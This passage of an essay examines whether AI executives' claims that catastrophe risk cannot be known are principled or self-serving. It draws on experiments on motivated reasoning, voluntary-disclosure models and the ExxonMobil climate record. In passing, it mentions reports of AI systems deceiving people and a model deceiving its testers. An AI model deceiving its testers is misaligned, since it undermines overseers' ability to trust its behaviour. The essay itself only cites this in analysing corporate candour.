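She then added risk, for example with a lottery that had a 50% chance of sending the Red Cross $16 and otherwise sent nothing. In one set of choices, the student could swap this lottery for a smaller, certain donation, so none of her own money was at stake. If she valued the lottery the same as a certain $8 donation, it was worth half the full amount to her. In another set, she could swap the same lottery for certain cash for herself. By her own exchange rate, she should have accepted no less than $5. If she accepted $4, she was treating the same risk as a bigger drawback when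 she stood to gain from doing so.

Exley did the same with lotteries that paid the student $10, and used seven probabilities from 5% to 95%. Her estimates imply these average values, as a percentage of what the same payment would be worth if it were certain:

| | Swapped for a certain payment to the same recipient | Swapped for a certain payment to the other recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for the charity | 52% | 42% |
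| Lottery for the student | 52% | 57% |

The students treated both kinds of lottery alike when their own money didn't compete with the charity's, so they had no special dislike of risky donations. But they valued a risky donation about 10 points lower when it competed with cash for themselves, and they valued a gamble for themselves about 5 points higher when it competed with a certain donation. Both changes in how they treated risk left them with more money.

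Suspicion that the Red Cross would waste the money, or that the experimenter wouldn't pass it on, could explain why students valued risky donations less, but not why they became keener on gambles for themselves. Exley also found the same pattern, if anything a stronger one, when she ran the experiment with 44 other students and the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

These averages come from only 57 of the 100 students. Of the rest, one gave inconsistent answers and 42 would never give up $10, even for a $30 donation, so Exley couldn't work out their exchange rates. When she included those 42 by assuming a rate of $30, the effects were larger.

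About 65% of the 57 students had an average shift in a self-serving direction, ranging from just under 1 point to 42 points. Even if nobody were biased, random variation in the answers would put up to about half of the students in that group, so the result doesn't show that 65% of people make excuses.

An executive who calls catastrophe unknowable but forecasts cures looks rather like a student who worries about risk only when it affects the charity. But Exley could hold the uncertainty fixed, because a 50% chance is the same whoever gets the money. An executive's critics can't hold it fixed, since the evidence about medicine differs from the evidence about extinction. Exley also inferred the excuse from the pattern of students' choices, and the students didn't have to give a reason for keeping the money.

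### When the odds are unknown

Exley's students knew the odds of every lottery. An executive who says that nobody can know the probability of catastrophe is talking about ambiguity, where the odds themselves are unknown. People usually prefer a gamble with known odds to an ambiguous one.

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, found that people's dislike of ambiguity can disappear when it helps them justify unfairness. They used a dictator game, in which one participant, the "dictator", decides what another gets. Dictators could choose a fairly equal split or an unfair one, which gave the recipient less and made the payment depend on a lottery. They chose the unfair split more often when the lottery's odds were unknown than when they knew the odds were 50%. Not knowing the odds apparently let them assume that the recipient would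 probably be fine.

*Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), an earlier version of this research, also found that dictators took this favorable view of ambiguity even when they could earn money by being accurate. But the bias disappeared when the experimenters held them to the attitude toward ambiguity they had shown before they could gain by changing it.

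These dictators treated unknown odds as a reason for optimism rather than for withholding judgement. Hassabis may have done something similar when he appealed to "cautious optimism", though he also cited the uncertainty as a reason to restrict his own company.

The finding about earlier attitudes suggests comparing what an executive says now with what he said before he had a company to protect, such as Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence. But Altman has learned a great deal about AI since then, which could explain any change in his views, whereas the dictators learned nothing new about the odds between the two measurements.

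### Choosing not to know

People can also create their own uncertainty by avoiding information. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) suspected that many people who share money don't really want a fair outcome. The researchers thought these people feel obliged to give because they don't want to seem selfish, even to themselves, and would rather keep the money if they had an excuse.

In the plain version of their game, a dictator could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. About 74% chose the fair split. In the other version, dictators knew what they would get themselves but not what the other person would get. It was equally likely that the payoffs were the same as before or that the $6 option was also better for the other person. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% chose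 the fair split.

A dictator who doesn't click can give a sound defence of taking the $6. As far as she knows, the other person is equally likely to get $1 or $5 whichever option she picks, so her extra dollar costs them nothing on average. Its weakness is that she could have found out what they would get. Similarly, an executive who claims that nobody can know might be reasoning soundly from the evidence he has, but that leaves open how hard he tried to get more.

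*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested whether some dictators had stayed uninformed because they hadn't bothered to click or didn't want to wait. Dictators chose between two folders, one that revealed the other person's payoffs and one that didn't, so both choices took the same effort. Fair choices fell from 78% in the plain version to 22% when dictators could avoid the information and interests conflicted, and 53% chose not to know. Only half of the 54 students were dictators, so each percentage represents very few people. Of the dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60% took the $6 anyway, compared with 25% in the original experiment. Larson and Capra could not rule out chance as the reason for this difference, but people can be selfish even without an excuse.

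They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The dictators therefore had little reputation to protect. If they wanted an excuse, they probably wanted it for themselves, which fits rationalization better than lying.

Later researchers have confirmed that many people avoid such information, but the effect on generosity is smaller than it first seemed. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When people could avoid the information, altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when they were given it, less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment. Vu and colleagues found evidence consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a good opinion of themselves.

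How many people stay ignorant depends heavily on the set-up. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) looked at 14 studies that used the original game and found rates of ignorance from 16% to 73%. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when they would see the information unless they declined it. Some researchers found no effect, for instance in a Norwegian sample and some donation experiments. Grossman and Hua add that inattention or limited memory may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance.

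Inattention can't be the whole explanation. Grossman and Hua report that people readily look for the information when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. A participant who hadn't noticed the button would miss it then too.

Exley's study suggests that some people are more prone to excuses than others. At the end, her students also played a version of this game with donations. About 20% of them gave up a dollar when they knew it would benefit the charity, but avoided finding out when they could and took the money. In her main experiment, these students valued risky donations about 15 points lower when cash for themselves was at stake, compared with about 6 points lower for students who chose to find out and gave up the dollar when they knew it would help. The same people thus tended to use both risk and ignorance as excuses, which makes it more reasonable to look for a consistent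 pattern in one executive's conduct.

Ignorance can also protect people from blame. Exley cites an experiment in which participants punished dictators less for a selfish decision if the dictators had avoided finding out whether it was selfish. Similarly, the public might blame a company less for a danger that nobody had estimated than for one its chief executive had put at 15%.

However, an executive can't press a button to learn the probability of an AI catastrophe. He can only get partial information, for example by testing models for dangerous behaviour or asking his safety researchers what they think. If he pays for such work and publishes the results, he isn't avoiding information, even if he never gives a p(doom). The comparison with the dictators is fairer when an executive says nobody can know and makes no effort to find out.

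### A higher bar for bad news

People may also demand more evidence for conclusions they don't like. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. The test strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Students who thought the news was bad took longer to accept the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

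This apparent double standard could be reasonable. A student who feels well has reason to be surprised by a bad result, and surprising results deserve a second look. An executive could defend his doubts about catastrophe in the same way, since human extinction would be extremely surprising. But the end of most disease within a decade would also be very surprising, so he would have to demand strong evidence for that too.

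A related claim is that people change their minds more readily after good news than after bad. In 2011 the economists David Eil and Justin Rao told participants how they compared with others in intelligence and looks. Participants revised their beliefs roughly as the laws of probability require after good news, but after bad news their revisions were much less predictable and took too little account of how strong the evidence was. Eil and Rao found no such difference when the information was not about the participants.

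Later experiments have not always found this bias. In 2019 the economist Alexander Coutts compared how people responded to news about themselves, news about money they might win, and neutral information. He found that they departed from ideal reasoning in much the same way in all three cases. If people are just as lopsided in processing neutral information, wishful thinking can't explain it.

In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues criticized a method that psychologists had often used to study the same bias. Participants estimate their own risk of a misfortune such as cancer, learn the average person's risk, and then estimate their own again. Such experiments had found that participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, but Shah and colleagues argued that perfectly rational people could produce the same result.

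Suppose a non-smoker thinks that the average risk of some disease is 30% and that her own is 20%. She then learns that the average is 25%. Researchers using this method would count that as bad news, because 25% is higher than her estimate for herself. But the average is lower than she had thought, so she should lower her own estimate. If she did, the researchers would record her as ignoring bad news when she had responded correctly to good news. Defenders of the method have replied that the bias remains after they correct for such problems, and the dispute continues.

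Research gives only weak grounds for expecting people to naturally discount bad news, so critics of AI executives should be careful about claiming, for example, that Hassabis learns more from AlphaFold's success than from reports of AI systems deceiving people. There is better evidence that people use doubt to justify a choice that benefits them.

### Believing one's own pitch

AI executives spend much of their time persuading investors, recruits and governments. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested whether arguing for a position changes what people privately believe. The study followed 473 debaters from 58 countries as they argued 19 motions at four international debating competitions. The organizers assigned debaters to a side at random, so people on the two sides should have started with the same beliefs on average, and a survey at the start confirmed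 that they did.

The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability that certain factual claims were true, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize. For a motion about freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, the related claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

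By then the two sides already disagreed about the facts. Debaters rated claims as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true if the claims helped their own side than if they helped their opponents. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side of the motion would do well in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. There was no clear difference in how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

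Hearing the other side did little to change this. After an hour of debate, the gap was about 5 points for facts and 8 for confidence, and most of the factual gap remained the next day. Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 in some rounds, with no clear effect. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts but no less biased in their confidence. The competition judges predicted both gaps fairly well, so the bias persists among people who could know about it.

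Each side moved by roughly half of the 7-point gap, so the average debater's beliefs changed by only 3 or 4 points. Relative to the normal spread of answers, the effect across all three measures was about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier effects may be larger because those studies used more polarizing issues, or because journals prefer striking results. The effect also varied a lot by topic. For a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the factual gap was more than three times the average.

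One of the laboratory experiments they review is closer to selling. Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche (2017) paid some participants a commission for recommending a particular investment. Participants who could earn the commission were 17 percentage points more likely to choose that investment for themselves. The experiment had only 99 participants, but the result suggests that some people who are paid to sell a product come to believe in it.

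It may also matter when people learn which side they are on. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and others, pairs of participants negotiated over a mock lawsuit. They disagreed more about a fair settlement if they knew their side before reading the evidence than if they found out afterward. A later replication found about half the original effect. Founders of AI companies usually know which side they are on before most of the evidence about their products arrives.

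Someone who has spent years pitching AI's benefits therefore probably believes in them somewhat more than he otherwise would. This is a reason to doubt his forecasts of cures, but also to think he is sincere. It doesn't explain why he would say that catastrophe is unknowable, since the debaters moved towards the beliefs that suited them rather than towards having no belief.

Self-persuasion could lead an executive to underestimate or overestimate the danger, depending on his pitch. If Huang often tells people that AI is safe, he may come to underestimate the risk. Anthropic's leaders tell investors and customers that the dangers are serious and that their company takes them seriously, so they could come to overestimate the risk.

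Part of the cause seems to be that debaters think of more arguments for their own side and don't correct for this. An executive whose staff keep giving him reasons why AI will succeed could make the same mistake. Debaters also scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they had to argue. If investors likewise find believers more convincing, they will tend to fund founders who were optimistic all along. Unlike the debaters, executives choose their side, so an executive's confidence isn't evidence that he has talked himself into it.

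### From students to chief executives

Most of these experiments involved small sums. Exley's students chose between amounts of about $10, and any single decision had less than a 0.2% chance of counting. Bias cost the debaters about €2 on average, even when the prize was €50. The head of an AI company has far more to gain from a convenient belief, but he also has more to lose if he is wrong, and more people check what he says. It isn't obvious which of these matters more.

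People also reason in convenient ways outside the laboratory, when the stakes are higher and the subject is important to them. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study in which squatters who received legal title to their land more or less by chance became more favourable to free markets. They also cite evidence that some people avoid tests for serious diseases.

Few of the participants resembled executives. Exley studied undergraduates, and the debaters averaged about 21 years old. The closest comparison Schwardmann and colleagues mention is a study of managers, who misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. But those managers were judging themselves rather than the risks of a technology.

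None of these experiments measured candor either. They recorded what people chose, what they believed and whether they looked for information, but not whether people with a frightening estimate told the public that no estimate was possible. To apply the results to AI executives, a critic has to assume that people use doubt to excuse silence much as they use it to excuse keeping money. That is plausible, but executives also have to consider how the public will react to what they say, and the anonymous students did not.

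Even a reliable average wouldn't show what a particular person is doing. In Vu and colleagues' data, about 60% of participants did not avoid the information, and some of those who did may just have been inattentive. A critic who knows only that an executive has something to gain can't tell which group the executive belongs to. Exley could describe individual students because each of them valued 28 lotteries, with and without their own money at stake. A critic would need a similar series of statements from one executive about comparably uncertain things, only some of which the executive would benefit from doubting.

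## When does a company say that it does not know?

An executive who says "nobody can know" may convince himself, but his audience can ask why he says it. Economists who study voluntary disclosure, meaning what firms reveal when no law makes them, have worked out when claiming ignorance should fool an audience, which depends mainly on how plausible the ignorance is.

### Why silence should fail

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published papers implying that a firm can't gain by hiding the facts about itself if everyone knows it has them and the firm could prove them for free.

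In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for his Stanford course, Smith explains this with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. People would then expect the silent students to average 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8. So every silent student above 2.9, such as one with 3.5, does better by revealing their grade average. Once they have all done so, people will expect only 2.45 from those still silent, and the students above 2.45 will want to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to lose by keeping quiet.

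Real firms withhold a lot of information, so at least one of the assumptions must often be false. Disclosure may be costly, for example because it helps a competitor. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs 0.1. Managers will then stay silent if their firm is worth less than 0.2. Silent firms are worth 0.1 on average, which is also what a firm worth 0.2 would have left after paying to disclose. Disclosure could also harm an AI company if a published test result showed attackers how to misuse its model. But a manager in that position can decline to answer without claiming that nobody knows.

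### Hiding among the ignorant

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information even when revealing it would do no harm except to change the share price. He answered that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), finding that managers disclose some of what they know and hide the rest because investors can't tell ignorance from bad news.

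A simple example shows how much managers hide. A firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its manager has learned that value with probability p. He can prove the value to investors or say nothing if he knows it, but can only say nothing if he doesn't. Investors pay what they expect the firm to be worth, and every manager wants the highest price.

Managers who know the value will reveal it if it is above some cut-off, t, and stay silent if it is below. The silent firms are therefore a mixture:

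- Firms with ignorant managers make up 1 − p of all firms and are worth 1/2 on average.
- Firms whose managers are hiding bad news make up p × t of all firms and are worth t/2 on average.

Investors can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value for any silent firm:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A manager whose firm is worth exactly t must get the same price whether he speaks or not. If silence paid more, managers just above the cut-off would also keep quiet, and if it paid less, managers just below it would speak. So the average has to equal t, which simplifies to:

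pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If managers know the value half the time, the cut-off is about 0.41. Out of 100 firms, 50 have managers who don't know the value, and these firms are worth 0.5 on average. About 21 have managers who hide bad news, and these firms are worth about 0.21 on average. The average across all 71 silent firms is 0.41, the same as the cut-off. If managers know the value 90% of the time, the cut-off falls to 0.24.

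| Chance that the manager knows | Cut-off, and price of a silent firm | Share of silent firms that are hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Pleading ignorance helps a manager more when investors find it plausible. A nearly worthless firm can pass for one worth 0.41 if investors think managers know the truth half the time, but only for one worth 0.09 if they think managers almost always know it. A manager with bad news therefore has a reason to make ignorance seem normal. "Nobody can know" does this better than "I don't know" because it covers every expert in the field. A listener who fully believes it puts p, the probability that an executive knows the truth, at zero, and so has no reason to suspect a silent executive of hiding anything.

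This lowers the price of firms whose managers really are ignorant. When p is 50%, such a firm is worth 0.5 on average but sells for 0.41, and the loss to these firms equals what managers with bad news gain by passing as ignorant. If Ibrahim really has no estimate of the risk of extinction, she is in the same position. Some listeners will suspect her of hiding one because other people in her industry might be.

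The degree of uncertainty about the hidden quantity matters less. Smith shows that if firms' values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), managers disclose equally often whether the curve is narrow or wide. A wider curve means some firms have much worse news to hide, but investors know this and expect worse of any silent firm, so the two effects cancel out. Applied to AI, this suggests that an enormous range of possible risks isn't in itself a good excuse for silence, and that it matters more whether the executive knows something about where in that range the risk lies.

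### What nobody can check

In the model, a manager who speaks can prove what he says. That assumption is reasonable for a grade or a drug trial, but not for a p(doom), because an executive who believes the risk is 20% can say "1%" as easily as one who believes it is 1%. Unraveling starts because the best student can show a transcript, and an executive has no similar proof of a forecast. Executives with low estimates can't distinguish themselves by speaking, so a listener should infer less from silence about a p(doom) than from silence about a verifiable fact.

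The theory applies better to the facts behind an estimate. An AI company can prove how often a model deceived its testers, or how its safety researchers answered a survey. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI companies know more about their systems than governments and outside researchers do. Companies often share only limited information, especially before a wide release, though they can have reasons for that. Outsiders can't be sure which tests a company has run, so they can't tell a company withholding an alarming result from one that never ran the test, which is very close to the situation Dye described.

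The model also gives managers only two options, to reveal everything or nothing. Real companies can be vague, and Jaworski and Sutton found that most UK-listed companies that mention AI risks do so vaguely. An executive who calls the risk of catastrophe "non-zero" is also being vague.

### Do managers hide bad news?

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for signs of withholding in share prices. They reasoned that if managers release or sometimes leak good news immediately, but let bad news build up until they have to release it, bad announcements should surprise investors more. The bad news included dividend cuts and revised forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a university review of the paper. Share prices did react more strongly to bad news than to good, and Kothari and colleagues concluded that managers delay bad news on average. This evidence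 is indirect, because investors might react more strongly to bad news even if it arrived on time, and it is evidence of delay rather than permanent concealment.

Researchers can't see what managers privately know, and earlier studies disagreed about whether managers tend to withhold bad news. In *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019), Bao and colleagues used the level of short selling (bets that a share price will fall) as a rough measure of private bad news, after adjusting for other influences on short selling. Companies that scored higher on this measure disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and their filings about important events. This is consistent with managers withholding bad news, provided the short sellers had noticed what the managers knew.

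But managers also disclose a lot of bad news. Smith cites an analysis of earnings forecasts which found that standard disclosure models can't explain how often the forecasts contain bad news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, also find many negative surprises in managers' forecasts. They explain this by supposing that each manager faces a different cost of disclosure, which investors can't observe. The cost can be negative, for instance if the firm would face a penalty for keeping quiet. In this model, Dye's ignorant manager has an infinite cost of disclosure.

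Smith suggests other reasons for frankness, such as a reputation for candor or fear of lawsuits. He also asks how a firm could lack useful information about its own earnings. If investors share his doubt, managers have little chance of claiming ignorance credibly, and Dye's model predicts that they will disclose most of what they know. An AI executive can claim ignorance about the risk of extinction much more credibly.

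Fear of the consequences of hiding bad news can also lead managers to disclose the worst news. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Schantl and Wagenhofer showed in a model like Dye's that managers may disclose good news and terrible news but hide what lies between. They disclose terrible news because the damage to their reputation from hiding it would outweigh the benefit of a higher price. This may be partly why Anthropic's prospectus mentions human extinction. A company can therefore be open about the worst possibility while keeping quiet about moderately worrying results.

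Audiences don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended heavily on what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

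People who listen to AI executives get almost no feedback of this kind, since they rarely find out what an executive privately believed. So an executive could benefit from silence even if it isn't very plausible that he knows nothing. A VoxEU column on this research recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

Researchers have a record of what the oil company ExxonMobil's own scientists were telling it about a danger, which they lack for most firms. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents, including internal papers, scientific publications and "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like editorials) in The New York Times. They recorded whether each document treated climate change as real, human-caused, serious and solvable.

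In its internal documents and peer-reviewed studies, ExxonMobil overwhelmingly acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, but most of its public communications promoted doubt. *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017) quotes one of the study's authors as saying that the company had contributed "quietly to climate science and loudly to raising doubts about it". Anyone could have read the scientific papers, so "quietly" doesn't mean secretly.

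This comparison is weaker for the years before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. The public communications in the study came from Mobil and the merged company, so what Exxon's scientists knew can't show that Mobil's advertisements before the merger were insincere.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for temperature projections and found 16, in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with outside academics. The researchers converted the graphs to numbers and compared each projection with actual temperatures up to 2019.

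Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were statistically consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the others missed because they assumed the wrong amount of carbon dioxide, and 12 of the 16 were consistent once this was taken into account. The highest figure in the paper, 83%, comes from counting each graph or table once even if it contains several scenarios. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with an average of 0.19°C in 18 projections from universities and governments.

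Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast would score 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming would score zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, and the academic and government ones 69%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the simpler of the two measures.

The scientists' confidence at the time is better evidence against the company than these scores, because nobody could have known in 1982 that the scientists would prove right. Their projections had an uncertainty of about 21% in either direction, compared with 16% for the independent projections, and ruled out the possibility that people were causing no warming. Their middle estimate for when the human effect would become detectable was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change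 announced in 1995 that it had detected the effect.

In public the company stressed doubt. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions" or justify drastic measures. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that we don't really know how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models aren't good enough. A 1982 projection by Exxon's scientists implies a difference of 1.3°C. Both men spoke for the merged company, so the problem with Mobil's advertisements doesn't arise here.

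In Dye's terms, the company was lowering p. Someone who thinks that nobody can predict the climate won't suspect an oil company of hiding a prediction. Supran and colleagues also report that five of the company's studies implied a limit on how much more carbon people could emit while keeping warming below 2°C or carbon dioxide below a set level. As far as they know, the company never told investors or the public about this limit, which could leave some of its oil and gas worthless.

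ExxonMobil says that its critics have accused it falsely. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran calls the 2023 study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of that claim. The journal that published the 2017 study also published a critical comment on it, and Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020.

Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral. They disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. Other researchers can repeat the temperature comparison, so this matters mainly for the public statements, where a critic can pick the most damning ones. But even if the company also made many milder statements, those by Raymond and Tillerson are hard to reconcile with its own projections.

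### How far the comparison with Exxon goes

Like Exxon, AI companies employ many of the people best placed to judge the danger of their products. When the companies' leaders say that nobody can know, the public can't easily tell whether those employees agree. Raymond's remark about predictions is close to Hassabis's objection that a p(doom) would imply more precision than exists. Both remarks contain some truth, since even good climate projections had wide margins of error.

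However, Exxon's scientists had a model whose numerical predictions proved accurate. Nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe. If Hassabis has a private estimate, it is a judgement, and later events may never show whether it was a good one. An extinction would leave nobody to check it, and if humanity is doing well in 2050, that won't prove that someone who put the risk at 10% was wrong.

Independent scientists had also reached almost the same figures as Exxon, so when the company emphasized doubt, it contradicted both its own staff and most of the field. AI experts, by contrast, disagree widely about the risk of extinction. An executive who says the experts don't know is describing a real disagreement, even if he has a firmer view.

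Another difference is that Raymond cited uncertainty as a reason not to take drastic measures, while Hassabis cited it as a reason for rules that could restrict his own employer. An executive following Exxon's example would be unlikely to request such rules.

The comparison with Exxon would be much stronger for things that AI companies can forecast and measure. Suppose a company's researchers predicted that its next model would be able to help build a biological weapon, while its chief executive said publicly that nobody knew when such a model might arrive. People could later check the researchers' prediction, as Supran and colleagues checked Exxon's. A critic trying to show that an AI company is feigning ignorance should look for internal forecasts like that rather than for a secret p(doom).

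### Managing what there is to know

Dye's model takes the manager's knowledge as given, but a company can influence that knowledge by deciding what to study. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes four ways companies could obstruct knowledge of AI risks. It draws on the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals.

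A company can influence which research happens and how. If it never runs a test, its executives can truthfully say they don't know the answer, much like the experimental participants who never clicked the button. It can also control who sees the results, both inside and outside the company. It can influence how much people trust the evidence, as ExxonMobil did when it called climate models unreliable, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all. Exxon did the research and even published some of it, so its main fault was how it talked about the evidence. An AI company could do worse by not running the tests.

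Ezell and Bucknall argue from incentives and from what other industries have done, which is a reason to watch for these practices but doesn't show how common they are at AI companies. They also discuss seven kinds of remedy:

- better scientific oversight
- changes to the rules on liability and immunity
- risk assessments by outsiders
- limits on confidentiality
- protection for whistleblowers and others who report risks
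- wider legal privileges
- compulsory experiments

Dye's model suggests that compulsory experiments would make it harder for a company to plead ignorance, because everyone would know that it had run the test. In the example with values from 0 to 1, if the chance that the manager is informed rises from 50% to 90%, the share of informed managers who stay silent falls from 41% to 24%. Compulsory outside assessments could go further by taking away the company's choice about what to reveal.

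*Damages and Materiality* describes a later model in which Dye found that higher damages for non-disclosure can lead companies to disclose less. Investors who expect compensation if a silent firm turns out to be hiding something have less reason to be wary of silence, so they pay more for silent firms. This gives managers more reason to keep quiet.

Some of the remedies could also work against each other. Limits on confidentiality would let outsiders see more of what a company has found, but might make it less willing to investigate. Wider legal privileges would presumably make it more willing, since it would not have to fear its findings turning up in court, but would let outsiders see less. A regulator would choose the limits if it thought companies were hiding results, and the privileges if it thought they were avoiding the tests.

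## Which tests separate principled reticence from self-serving silence?

To tell principled reticence from self-serving silence, a critic has to identify the rule the executive claims to follow, then look for times when following it went against the executive's interests. Seven tests can help. People can fail most of them for innocent reasons, so the results are stronger evidence together than singly, provided they are independent.

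### Equal standard

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the rancher has no claim to the ox. But when he wants a banker to return his deposit, he accepts the ordinary idea that people stay the same. Alexander objects to Heraclitus using the philosophy only to get other people's cows, not to the philosophy itself, which Heraclitus could live by if he were willing to own nothing.

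Alexander also describes a "Science Czar" who keeps rejecting studies that favor a minimum wage. One has too weak a statistical result, another shows only a correlation, and even a huge randomized trial might suffer from publication bias. Then he accepts a study of six restaurants in Ohio that found a nonsignificant trend the other way. Each of his objections is sensible, so examining them one at a time wouldn't expose his bias. An executive's reasons for refusing to give a p(doom) may be just as sensible, so a critic has to check whether he applies them consistently elsewhere.

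The test is to state the executive's reason for silence as a general rule that doesn't mention catastrophe, such as "I don't give odds on events that have no precedent and that experts disagree about," and then check whether his forecasts of AI's benefits from the same period follow it. He fails if he gives odds or a date for an unprecedented benefit that experts dispute and can't point to a relevant difference in the evidence.

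Whether an executive breaks his own rule depends heavily on how the critic words it. Anyone who says when a train will arrive breaks the rule "nobody can predict the future." The rule "I don't give percentages for human extinction" is so narrow that no claim about cancer could break it. A fair critic would take the executive's own words and ask somebody who hasn't read his benefit forecasts to turn them into a rule. If he objected only to false precision, for example, he may still say "probably within ten years" about a cure without breaking it.

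Executives' remarks on subjects that hardly affect their companies, such as an election or the next pandemic, could serve as a control for their silence about catastrophe. Alexander uses Mormonism this way, calling it "the control group for Christianity", when he suggests testing whether an argument for the Gospels works equally well for Mormonism. An executive who readily gives odds on a pandemic that experts disagree about has some reason other than expert disagreement for not giving a p(doom). One who refuses to give odds on anything is like the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose doubts about IQ Alexander accepts because Shalizi is just as strict about everything else.

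Alexander was mostly writing about people who hold an opponent's claims to an impossible standard. An executive who says "nobody can know" holds one of his own forecasts to that standard. This looks like modesty, so a listener is less likely to notice if he is less strict about his other claims.

### Matched questions

Psychologists who study political bias have a similar problem. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, explain that people call it hypocrisy when someone judges opponents more harshly for "similar or identical" conduct. Researchers can make the conduct identical in an experiment. *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations* reports a study that kept the moral principle fixed and changed only who was involved. Conservatives thought the principle was more relevant when corporations or other conservatives were the victims, and less relevant when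 those groups were the perpetrators. Liberals did the same for the news media and other liberals.

A critic of AI executives can compare what one speaker says about good and bad outcomes while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The critic looks for pairs of statements about the same period, preferably from the same interview, such as one about curing most cancer by 2036 and one about an AI catastrophe by 2036. For each statement, the critic records any number, range or date and how strongly the speaker hedged. The speaker fails the test if he regularly gives dates and odds for good outcomes but only adjectives for bad ones, and the evidence doesn't justify the difference. A speaker who says "probably" about the cure and "probably not" about the catastrophe passes, since he is equally precise about both. The critic can also check whether both forecasts could be true together.

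Journalists seldom ask executives about benefits and catastrophe in the same way, so comparable pairs of answers are hard to find in existing interviews. An interviewer could ask, "How likely is it that AI will have ended most cancer by 2036, and how likely is it that AI will have caused a catastrophe by then?" Different interviewers should ask the two questions in different orders.

Even someone with nothing to gain can answer well-matched questions about benefits and risks differently. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) recounts an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. When researchers described the options as lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options as deaths, only 22% preferred the certain outcome. If people reason differently about gains and losses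 even when the facts are identical, an executive might treat cures and catastrophes differently for reasons unrelated to his shares.

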